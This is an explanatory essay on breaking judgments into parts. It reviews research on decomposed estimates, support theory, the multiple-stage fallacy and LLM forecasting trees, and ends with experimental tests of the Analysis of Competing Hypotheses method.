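*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) compared direct estimates with estimates broken into parts in a study of 151 students. About half answered questions directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970 (the answer is 51 million). For that question, the others estimated the population, family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the packs used per owner and the share of film that was colour. The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so an estimate of half or twice the truth has an error of 2.

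Students who were given the smaller questions did significantly better than those who answered directly in nine of thirteen comparisons, and worse in only one. Splitting the question helped most on the least familiar subjects. When asked how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64% of those who answered directly were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those who worked through the parts. Splitting made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which most students roughly knew.

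MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found in *Judgmental Decomposition* that splitting a problem can also make estimates less accurate. They gave ten problems to 280 people and again compared direct and split estimates.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Average error, direct | Average error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
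| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
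| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions and hurt with three of the four small ones. People find very large numbers hard to picture, and splitting can replace them with percentages and averages that are easier to understand. Even researchers struggle with large numbers. The 1975 paper originally gave the number of postcards in a radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the figure without questioning it.

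Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants failed because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors were not independent. One part was the US population, and half of them got it wrong by a factor of about 2 or more. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting helps only if people are very unsure of the quantity, its value is extreme, and they can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole.

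These results probably overstate the benefit for an analyst ranking hypotheses. The large gains came from quantities that people could misjudge by a factor of 50 or 90. An analyst who says 40% when 60% would be right makes a much smaller error, so there is less to gain. Very improbable hypotheses are an exception. MacGregor and Armstrong mention the chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year, about 1 in 100 million, which few people could guess directly.

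In another respect, though, the experiments understate the benefit, because participants had to guess facts that an analyst could look up. How well the method works also depends on who splits the question. In 1975, a professor and two of the researchers wrote the smaller questions. Eleven students who split two problems themselves did worse on both than eleven who received ready-made parts, though the groups were too small for the difference to be significant.

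### Support theory

Splitting can also distort a comparison between hypotheses. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event it describes. Each description has a *support*, written *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone judges how probable A is as opposed to B, the answer is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

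The theory's main claim is that support for a hypothesis tends to grow when its description names its parts. "An employee, a rival firm or a terrorist stole the canister" describes the same event as "someone stole the canister" if those are the only possible thieves, but it brings more possibilities to mind and makes each one more noticeable.

Suppose "stolen" and "misplaced" each have a support of 10, so each gets 50%. The analyst then splits theft by culprit and finds a support of 6 for an employee, 5 for a rival firm and 4 for a terrorist. If these are added together, theft's support rises to 15 and its probability to 15 / 25, or 60%, without any new evidence. If splitting misplacement into the wrong shelf, the wrong room and the wrong site also raised its support to 15, both hypotheses would return to 50%. The hypothesis that the analyst has examined in most detail therefore has an unfair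 advantage, and it is often the one the analyst already favoured.

In experiments, people gave a hypothesis a higher total probability when they judged its parts separately. In one, people put the probability that an American's death is due to natural causes at 58%. Others judged the causes one by one and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. To test whether people take a mention of cancer as a hint that it is common, Tversky and Koehler had people estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of their own telephone number. People could not take a random digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

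Experts show the effect too. Tversky and Koehler found it among Stanford physicians assessing a hypothetical emergency patient. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, found it among lawyers in six studies of injury, custody and antitrust cases. Detail about the ways of winning a case made people more inclined to refuse a settlement, and detail about the ways of losing made them more inclined to accept one.

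The theory also explains how an analyst can overestimate the probability of each of three rival hypotheses. Suppose each of the three canister hypotheses has a support of 10. An analyst who judges each one against "something else happened" should give that alternative a support of 20, but may give it only 15 because it doesn't name the other two hypotheses. Each hypothesis then gets 10 / 25, or 40%, for a total of 120%. This is one way an analyst can reach the excessive totals that a Dutch book exploits.

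Later experiments found exceptions. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that naming typical examples had no effect on the judged probability and naming unusual ones lowered it. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". They propose that unusual examples crowd out the common ones, such as cancer, that people would otherwise have thought of.

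In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai found that varied examples raised probability judgements more than similar ones did (*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*). Participants judged an Italian businessman more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", though both phrases cover every city in Europe.

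The probabilities people give to competing hypotheses can also add up to less than 100%. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked some people how likely it is that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others how likely it is that petrol freezes at a lower temperature than alcohol. The two average answers fell short of 100% in total, probably because most people know of little evidence for either claim.

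Describing some hypotheses in more detail than others can therefore push a ranking in either direction. An analyst who lists only unusual thieves, such as a collector of radioactive materials, might make theft look less likely than if the list had simply said "stolen". No standard correction can fix this, so it is safer to describe the competing hypotheses in similar detail and to include the common cases.

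### The conjunction fallacy and the multiple-stage fallacy

A hypothesis can be broken into the different ways it could be true or into the things it requires. Each additional way can only raise its probability, and each additional requirement can only lower it, but intuitive estimates don't always follow this rule.

The best-known example is Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's description of Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people judged it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People make this mistake, called the *conjunction fallacy*, because the added detail fits the description and makes a better story. An analyst who writes "bank teller" and "feminist" as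 separate parts and multiplies their probabilities can't make it, which is a good reason to split detailed scenarios.

However, multiplying the probabilities of the parts can make the estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticises a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a probability of 50%, and put his overall chance at 2%. After Trump had passed four of the stages, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%. Trump won the nomination.

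Yudkowsky identifies three errors in this kind of forecast:

- The forecaster multiplies the probability of each stage as it looks today. The correct figure is its probability *given* that all the earlier stages have succeeded.
- The forecaster overlooks other routes to the outcome, so that some of the listed stages are not really necessary.
- People avoid extreme probabilities, so they give even a nearly certain stage something like 90%. Ten stages with a true probability of 97% each give 74%, but ten at 90% give 35%.

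An example with invented figures shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate and an 80% chance that he is a weak one. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 40% chance.

| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the first stage | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Chance of passing any one stage | 90% | 40% | 50% |
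| Chance of passing all six | 53% | 0.4% | 11% |
| Probability after four successes | 86% | 14% | 100% |
| Chance of passing the last two | 81% | 16% | 72% |

Each stage has a 50% chance on its own, as Silver said, but the chance of passing all six is 11% instead of 1.6%. The stages share a cause, the candidate's strength, so success at one makes success at the next more likely. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the market's figure.

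The nomination doesn't prove that Silver was wrong, because events with a 2% chance do happen. Yudkowsky accepts that a low probability may have been reasonable in August 2015 but objects to how Silver calculated it. He also advises against this style of reasoning altogether, which seems too strong. Multiplying is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier stages into account, and the alternative is often a guess that ignores the requirements.

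In the discussion that followed, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Another commenter thought people more often trust badly oversimplified models too much than trust their conclusions too little. Several disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets critics dismiss any multi-stage argument without finding a mistake in it.

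Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that future medicine will revive people frozen after death. Kaufman used about thirty stages. One reader found none of the three errors obvious in his figures. Another replied that conditioning thirty stages on one another is daunting. If all the early stages went well, cryonics would probably have become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later stages more likely too. Kaufman had already produced a shorter version without the stages he thought very likely to succeed. This is sensible because such stages add little information and each one adds a chance of a small underestimate.

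### Analytica

Researchers can use language models to test splitting on hundreds of real questions. *Analytica* (Cheng, Richardson and Chin, 2026) describes a system that starts with a proposition, such as "the best strategy for Nvidia shares over the next year is to buy". One agent splits it into a tree of simpler propositions, usually with about ten at the lowest level. Other agents research each of these and score how likely it is to be true. A final agent combines the scores, level by level, up to the original proposition.

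The test used 736 events, all settled after the training cutoff of the model, OpenAI's o3. In 223 of them, taken from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, the system chose among outcomes such as the winner of an election. In the other 513, it chose whether to bet on a rise or a fall in a share, index, fund, currency or commodity over one year. An answer counted as correct if the system gave the highest probability to the option that paid best. Random guessing was correct 48% of the time.

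The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores. With logical rules, the agent writes a formula that multiplies probabilities for "and" and uses A + B − A × B for "or". With free judgement, it reads the reports and scores below a proposition and chooses a probability. With the linear rule, it multiplies each part's score by a weight and adds the results plus a small constant. The researchers also tried an unweighted average. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three kinds of research agent.

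| | Basic web search | Agent that also writes and runs code | OpenAI's Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree | 53.9% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Tree, logical rules | 57.6% | 62.8% | 66.3% |
| Tree, free judgement | 63.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Tree, simple average | 63.6% | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| Tree, linear rule | 65.6% | 70.1% | 71.1% |

The tree improved accuracy in every case, and the linear rule always performed best. With Deep Research, a simple average of the parts gave more than half of the gain, so a large part of the benefit came from researching several smaller questions and pooling the answers.

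Adding a tree with the linear rule also raised the cost of Deep Research from $4 to about $14 per event, so some of the gain may come from doing more research. Extra computation doesn't explain all of it, however. Forest of Thoughts, a method that runs several lines of reasoning on the whole question and pools their answers, reached 60.7% with basic web search, while the linear tree reached 65.6% at about half the cost.

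Most of the gain came from the prediction markets, where Deep Research alone scored 47%, about the same as guessing, and the linear tree scored 64%. On the financial events, accuracy rose by only about 4 percentage points. Many of the assets in those events also tend to rise and fall together, so the 513 events provide less evidence than 513 independent events would.

The probabilities improved less than the choices. The Brier score measures the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 25. Deep Research alone scored 26.2, while the linear rule and the model's free judgement both scored 22.8.

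### Noise and correlated parts

The linear rule is less sensitive to a wrong score than multiplication is. If a hypothesis has parts A and B, each 90% probable, multiplying them gives 81%. The linear formula 0.1 + 0.4 × A + 0.4 × B, one of the paper's illustrations, gives 82%. If an agent wrongly scores A at 50%, the product drops to 45%, but the linear result drops only to 66%. This is because the product multiplies the error in A by B's probability, here 0.9, while the linear formula always multiplies it by 0.4. When Cheng and colleagues added random errors to the scores, the logical rules performed much worse and the linear rule held up well. Free judgement barely changed, because the agent relied mainly on the written reports.

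The logical rules can also lead to the multiple-stage fallacy. One of the agent's formulas multiplied the probabilities of three parts, then multiplied the result by 80% for an extra "assumption" that nothing unforeseen would happen. If each part had a probability of 70%, the formula would give 27%, even if the parts were strongly correlated.

However, the linear rule, like a plain average, is a poor choice for a hypothesis with strictly necessary parts, such as the one about Hakka's chemical weapons. It suits market questions because a share price has many contributing causes and few necessary ones.

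Correlation is a problem for the linear rule too, though a smaller one than for products. The weighted sum of the parts' probabilities is the same whether or not the parts tend to be true together, but correlated errors in those probabilities don't fully cancel. Suppose the rule averages ten parts, and the typical error in each score is 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is about 6 points. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is about 15 points, and averaging a hundred parts instead of ten only reduces it to about 14.

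Cheng and colleagues argue that the random error shrinks towards zero as the tree grows, but this holds only if the parts' errors are nearly independent, which seems doubtful when the same model scores every part using the same search engine. They instruct the splitting agent to find independent parts, but acknowledge that guaranteeing independence, or estimating the correlations, remains an open problem. Accuracy did rise as they enlarged the trees to about a hundred lowest-level propositions, so the errors were not fully shared.

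For events with two options, the system built a tree for only one and gave the other the rest of the 100%. Cheng and colleagues say this loses no information, which is true for a perfectly consistent judge. But a model that shares the human tendency would favour whichever option it examined in detail. Building trees for both options and adding up the results, as support theory recommends, would show whether the model does this.

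Splitting doesn't help every model. On a separate benchmark of about 4,400 claims from materials science, splitting claims into a tree raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 62% to 70% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 66% to 59%. GPT-4o-mini was the oldest model tested, and the researchers suggest it may not reason well enough for the task. All these models are well behind the best current ones, so the gain may be larger or smaller now.

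### Conditions for a useful split

An analyst should split rival hypotheses to the same depth and in the same way. If the case for weapons lists three requirements at 60% each, and the case for pesticide is a single statement at 55%, the comparison is unfair to the weapons hypothesis. Making pesticide also requires a chemist, materials and money, which the 55% may ignore. Likewise, an analyst who lists three kinds of thief should also list three ways of misplacing a canister.

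The analyst should then go through the parts in order and ask how probable each one would be if all the earlier ones were true. It helps to imagine that the earlier parts are true and to look for a common cause, such as a rich backer in Hakka's case. The analyst can merge parts that are almost certain with their neighbours. Having different people estimate the parts from different sources makes shared errors less likely.

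Finally, the analyst should compare the combined estimate with a direct one, preferably from someone who hasn't seen the parts. If several people can make estimates, MacGregor and Armstrong recommend comparing how widely the answers vary under each method, and using the direct estimates if those vary less.

When the estimate from the parts differs from a direct estimate, the analyst has reason to look for the cause. Suppose the weapons hypothesis requires Hakka to have the expertise, the materials and the money, and these are independent, with a probability of 60% each. The hypothesis then has a probability of 22%, but a colleague directly estimates 40%. The colleague's figure implies that if Hakka has the expertise, the chance that it also has the materials and the money is about two in three, while independence implies about one in three. The analyst can ask the colleague why the three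 should go together so often. The 22% is too low if the colleague gives a plausible common cause, and the 40% is too high if the colleague forgot about the money.

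## Do people judge better when they use the evidence table?

Heuer's matrix also breaks a judgement into smaller ones, because the analyst fills in one cell at a time before comparing the hypotheses. Researchers have tested whether this helps by giving the same case to people who use ACH and people who don't. Some measured accuracy, which requires a case with a known answer, and others measured *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and give it too much weight. Heuer designed ACH mainly to reduce this bias.

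### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The case of the captured man and the four tribes, which showed how ACH leaves out prior probabilities, comes from an experiment on how accurately analysts judge. Mandeep Dhami, David Mandel and colleagues gave it to 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. A randomly chosen half had just taken the organisation's half-day ACH course and had to follow the method's eight steps. The other half took the course afterwards and could work however they liked. The man in the case has taken a truth serum, so his answers can be trusted.

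The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probabilities, treating the features as independent within each tribe: 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

| | ACH | Own approach |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
| Ranked two or more tribes equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
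| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

Some analysts in the second group did not record a conclusion for every tribe, which is why its numbers vary. Guessing would pick the right tribe a quarter of the time, so neither group did much better than that. The difference in average error could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from ACH reducing the error by 2 points to ACH increasing it by 11, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely, but a fair amount of harm is possible.

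The method causes both the ties and the neglect of population shares, because its count gives three of the tribes the same score and ignores how common each tribe is. About half of the untrained analysts thought to use the population shares, while only three of those who had just taken the course did.

ACH did help analysts judge how useful each feature was for identifying the man's tribe. The researchers compared the analysts' ratings with a mathematical measure of how much each feature improves the chance of choosing correctly, and the average correlation was 0.68 for the ACH group and 0.17 for the others. Heuer expected this benefit from working across the rows. But ACH users who judged the features better were no more accurate about the tribes, while in the other group the better judges of features made smaller errors. The researchers suggest that ACH users lose what they learn from the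 rows when they add up the columns. That seems plausible, because a very useful feature can count only as −1 or −2 in the column total.

Both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, though the man could belong to only one. When the researchers asked only whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to about 95% to 98%. Support theory predicts this pattern, and using ACH did not prevent it.

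### Correcting and averaging the answers

Adjusting the analysts' numbers afterwards improved accuracy much more. The first adjustment changed each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. If an analyst gives the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and subtracting 5 points from each leaves 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Across all 50 analysts, this reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. The simpler method of dividing each probability by the total reduced it to 13. After the correction, the two groups were about equally accurate, so most of the ACH group's extra error came from its higher totals.

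The correction only made the analysts about as accurate as someone who knew nothing about the man. A person who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25% would be wrong by 17, 10, 21 and 6 points, or 13.5 on average. The correction also can't change which hypothesis ranks first, because it subtracts the same amount from every probability or divides them all by the same number.

Averaging several people's answers can change the order of the hypotheses. The researchers drew groups of various sizes from the 50 analysts and averaged their corrected probabilities. Groups of two or three gave most of the improvement, and the average of all 50 had an error of 9 points, 61% lower than that of the original answers. Some of this improvement would occur even with random answers, because their average also approaches 25% for each tribe. The ranking is better evidence that the analysts knew something,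 because their averages put the tribes in an increasingly accurate order as the groups grew, while averages of random numbers did not. Giving more weight to analysts whose own probabilities were more consistent with each other did not improve on a plain average.

These results all come from a single case with fairly even probabilities, where any method that pulls estimates towards 25% will look good. Such a method might look worse if one tribe had a probability of 97%. The averaging result has some support from another experiment, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, in which people judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) report in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that averaged judgements from before ACH were more accurate than those from after it, and that the gap widened with group size.

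That experiment also tested double counting. Two of the clues were perfectly correlated, as the film of the truck and the guard's log would be if the log always recorded whatever the camera filmed. ACH users tended to rate both as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. One explanation is that people who see two matching rows copy the marks from one to the other.

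### Evidence from doubtful informants

Analysts rarely get exact percentages from a source who is sure to be truthful. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a suspect had sprayed graffiti, and asked whether he was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check that made one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants. Each informant was rated on a NATO scale, where A1 means the source is completely reliable and the information completely credible, and F3 means the source's reliability cannot be judged and the information is possibly true.

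Such a case has no correct answer, so the researchers checked each participant's judgments against that participant's own beliefs. Before seeing any cases, participants said what probability they attached to each word and code. Suppose a participant said that "likely" means 75%, that an F3 informant is right 55% of the time and that an A1 informant is right 95% of the time. In one case, the suspect is likely a street artist according to the background check, an F3 informant agrees, and an A1 informant calls him a gang member. The odds that he is a street artist start at 3 to 1. The first informant's report multiplies them by 55/45 and the second's by 5/95, giving a 16% probability that he is a street artist.

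About half of the participants used a form modelled on the PARC program that took them through the ratings and had them add up the scores. The others judged the cases without it. The form did not significantly change how close people came to the probabilities implied by their own numbers. Both groups favoured the answer that their own numbers made more likely only 65% of the time. They were also far too cautious. The probabilities implied by their numbers were on average 33 points away from 50%, such as 83% for one answer and 17% for the other, but the probabilities they gave were only 13 points away after the researchers adjusted them to add up to 100%.

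The six cases were three cases and their mirror images, with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped. A consistent person would swap the probabilities as well. On average, ACH users' answers to a case and its mirror image differed by 22 points, and the other group's by 18. The difference is small and just short of statistical significance, but it is the opposite of what agencies intend when they recommend ACH to make reasoning more consistent.

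Karvetski and Mandel also found that ACH users gave weight to worthless reports. If a participant thinks an F3 informant is right half the time, the informant's claim should count equally for both answers. ACH users instead rated such claims as favouring whichever answer the informant named, with about a third of the weight they gave to a perfectly reliable report. An analyst with many such sources naming the same suspect could wrongly conclude that the case against that suspect is strong.

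This experiment measured whether people's judgements were consistent with each other, and consistent judgements can still be wrong. But in the tribe experiment, inconsistency accounted for most of the ACH group's extra error, so the result gives no reason to expect that ACH would have made the graffiti judgements more accurate.

### Confirmation bias

An early test of structured methods had more encouraging, though mixed, results. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, ran an experiment with analysts at military intelligence centres and published it in 2000. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), he concluded that intelligence analysis would benefit from more structured approaches. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues note in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004) that ACH helped his analysts find the correct answer to one problem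 but not to the other, and that each problem had fewer than 20 items of evidence.

Cheikes and colleagues used 60 items of evidence about the 1989 explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. Its cause has never been conclusively established. The three hypotheses were that a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction caused a spark, and that the gun captain hid a device among the bags to kill himself and others. The researchers rated every item themselves and arranged the evidence in four batches. The first two batches favoured ramming and sabotage, and the last two weakened those hypotheses, so friction should have come out ahead.

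Twenty-four employees of a research corporation took part by email, and half of them used ACH. After each batch of evidence, they divided 100 points among the hypotheses. Bias would show up as a correlation between how strongly people believed a hypothesis after one batch and how favourably they rated the evidence about it in the next. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, but the difference was not significant.

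The effect of ACH differed with experience, which the averages don't show. Among the twelve people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among the twelve former or current analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference that was not significant. So ACH seems to have helped beginners but not analysts, the people it is meant for. The p-value for beginners was under 0.001, but this overstates the strength of the evidence because the test compared seven people with five and treated nine correlations from the same few people as if each came from a new group.

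ACH also changed the direction of people's mistakes. Both groups sometimes saw meaning in items that the researchers considered neutral. People without ACH usually took such an item as support for a hypothesis (61 times out of 78), while ACH users were about evenly split (53 out of 101). ACH users did not make fewer mistakes, and they were not significantly more willing to give up the hypothesis they had favoured after the first batch of evidence.

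Martha Whitesmith later tested whether the version of ACH that the UK's Cabinet Office teaches to intelligence staff reduces confirmation bias and *serial position effects*, in which the first or last items people read influence them too much. It did not significantly reduce the share of participants who showed either. The possibility that somebody was lying had the most influence on whether participants judged a piece of information credible.

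In the tribe experiment, Dhami and colleagues checked the 50 analysts' written work for several signs of confirmation bias. ACH users were more thorough. More of them listed all twelve features (23 of 25, against 17 in the other group) and considered how diagnostic each one was (20 against 8). Fifteen checked how much their conclusion depended on particular items, compared with one in the other group.

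But the bias that ACH is meant to correct was rare even among untrained analysts. Of the 20 whose working could be checked, only four counted just the evidence in favour of a tribe, and most weighed the evidence on both sides. Most of the ACH users also weighed both sides, against their instructions. Only five of the 25 followed Heuer's rule of counting inconsistencies alone.

### Hypotheses in rows or in columns

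Even if analysts already weigh both sides, the matrix might help by setting out the evidence clearly. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* with 161 staff and students at a UK university. Each participant read a finished assessment of two hypotheses, with twelve items of evidence already marked as consistent or inconsistent. One group saw Heuer's layout, with the hypotheses as columns, another saw a table with the hypotheses as rows, and a third read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

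The researchers designed the marks so that each person's choice would reveal how that person reasoned. Counting a double mark as two, the totals in Heuer's layout were:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | 9 | 6 |
| Evidence against | 10 | 4 |
| Balance | −1 | +2 |

People who look only at supporting evidence pick A, while those who follow Heuer or weigh both sides pick B. In Heuer's layout, which puts the hypotheses in columns, 62% chose A, compared with 67% of those who read the paragraphs and 39% of those who saw the hypotheses in rows. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read everything about one hypothesis across a row than down a column.

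The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the two tables printed in the paper differ. In the version with rows, hypothesis B has one more point for it and one more against it. A's lead in supporting evidence is therefore 9 to 7 instead of 9 to 6, and if the participants saw these versions, some may have chosen B for that reason. The participants also read a table that somebody else had filled in, whereas ACH users fill it in themselves and then add up the scores.

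In the second part of the study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets got similar tables in Heuer's layout. Two-thirds weighed both supporting and contrary evidence, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% only on contrary evidence. They did far better than the students with the same layout, so swapping the table's rows and columns may do little for professionals.

The researchers then added credibility ratings that should have reversed the choice. Of the analysts who weighed both sides, 98% changed their answer, compared with a third of those who relied on contrary evidence, as Heuer recommends. The second group had only nine members, but the result fits the objection that a rule for ignoring supporting evidence also discards information about its credibility.

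### Law students and expert witnesses

Several researchers have also tried ACH on lawyers and forensic psychologists, who have to compare rival accounts of what happened. As Dhami and colleagues describe it, Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a scenario that suggested a suspect was guilty and let them ask for further evidence. One group learned ACH, and the other only read about cognitive bias. Both groups asked more questions that could clear the suspect than incriminate him, and both then thought him less likely to be guilty. The two groups' estimates of his guilt did not differ.

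Only about a third of the students in the ACH group reported using the evidence table, and on average they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100. The rest can hardly have benefited from it. Neither group showed the bias, so there was also little for ACH to reduce. An earlier experiment on legal proceedings by Otzipka and Volbert, published in 2025, also found that ACH did not improve how people looked for evidence, evaluated it or recognised which items were diagnostic.

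Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, then tried to create a bias for ACH to remove. Experts tend to favour the side that hires them (*adversarial allegiance*). The study recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess the credibility of witnesses, and asked them to act as experts in a suspected case of child sexual abuse. Each received a letter saying that they had been hired by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The letters from the defence and the alleged victim's lawyer also argued for that side. Everyone received the same deliberately ambiguous case file, so the study could measure bias but not accuracy.

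The ACH group used an online matrix with three hypotheses: the account was true, the alleged victim was lying, or other people had influenced the account through suggestion. They entered the evidence, rated it against each hypothesis and removed the items that did not distinguish between the hypotheses. The control group used the standard German approach, which also requires experts to consider alternative hypotheses and try to rule them out, but does not prescribe a table.

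The researchers scored the evidence each person considered most important from −1 (all of it counted against the account) to +1 (all of it supported the account). In the control group, experts for the defence averaged −0.80 and experts for the victim's side averaged −0.66. In the ACH group, the averages were −0.94 and −0.71. The gap between the two sides was larger with ACH (0.23 compared with 0.14), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ratings of the account's credibility did not differ significantly between the sides or the methods.

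The design leaves little room for ACH to show a benefit, since the control group was already using a looser version of the same idea and scores close to −1 can't fall much further. The study shows that filling in the matrix adds no detectable protection for people who already have to consider alternatives. It doesn't show whether the matrix would help an expert who isn't required to do so.

### Were the tests fair?

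Supporters of ACH can object that the participants hardly knew the method. The UK analysts had half a day of training, the Canadian graduates an introductory slide and instructions on the form, and the German psychologists only written guidance. But Otzipka and Volbert mention a pilot study in which a practice case with feedback brought no extra benefit. The UK organisation also gave its own staff half a day of training, so that experiment tested ACH as the organisation taught it. Still, none of the experiments compared people who had used ACH regularly for years with equally experienced people who had not, and skill with the method might matter.

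A related defence of ACH is that participants skipped steps, but the data give fairly good grounds for rejecting it for the matrix and the count. In the tribe experiment, following the rule strictly would have produced a three-way tie for first place, so analysts did not lose a correct answer by departing from it. In the graffiti and witness experiments, the online forms made people complete the main steps, and ACH still brought no benefit. Steps are skipped outside the laboratory too, and Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

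A sample of 24 people is too small to settle anything, and one of 50 is too small to detect a modest effect. The later experiments, with 227, 191 and 159 people, are better and found the same result, but they only partly answer the complaint about small samples. Otzipka and Volbert planned for 206 participants but could not find enough who passed their test of background knowledge. Their final sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. A small benefit might be worth having if ACH took no time, but an analyst could spend that time asking a colleague for a second estimate.

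The complaint that the tasks are artificial is stronger. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method which doesn't help with neat problems is unlikely to help with messy ones. That isn't obvious, because Heuer recommended the table for people who have more evidence than they can hold in their heads, and twelve percentages on a sheet of paper don't strain memory much. The table might help only with more complicated problems. The best evidence against the objection is the USS Iowa experiment, where the former analysts read 60 items and ACH did not reduce their bias, but only five of them used it.

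It matters less that many participants were students or members of the public. Whitesmith's meta-analysis in *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter of her 2020 book on ACH, found no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of reasoning. Conditions such as the amount of information and whether people had to rely on memory probably did make a difference. This suggests the experiments should have varied the load on memory, but most didn't.

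Of the 25 UK analysts who could work however they liked, 16 drew a table, and 14 of those put the hypotheses in columns as Heuer does. The experiment therefore compared the full ACH procedure with whatever analysts do unaided, which often includes a table, so it provides little evidence about whether a table is better than no table.

The experiments provide the least evidence about the first step of ACH, listing the hypotheses. In the tribe, graffiti, battleship and expert witness cases, the researchers gave the ACH users the list. But an analyst who overlooks the true answer does more damage than one who gives it 30% instead of 46%, and the fault-tree experiments showed that people are bad at noticing gaps in a list. Dhami and colleagues describe one small study of 27 junior engineers that did count hypotheses, in which ACH users did not consistently produce more than users of two other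 techniques. The result is weak evidence, since neither of the other techniques is mainly for testing hypotheses and some of the comparison group already knew ACH. The matrix could even make analysts more likely to miss a hypothesis, if three columns look as complete to them as the shortened fault tree did to the students.

Supporters also claim that ACH leaves a record of the reasoning that colleagues can check. The tribe experiment gives some reason for doubt. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix, while all 16 of the untrained analysts whose work allowed a comparison reached the conclusion that their working implied. Only one ACH user applied the ratings consistently from one feature to the next. A reviewer who read a mismatched matrix would be misled about why the analyst chose a tribe, but one who compared it with the conclusion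 could spot the mismatch and ask about it. None of these experiments gave the matrices to a reviewer, so they cannot show how often that would happen.

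## Do argument diagrams and group tools improve analysis?

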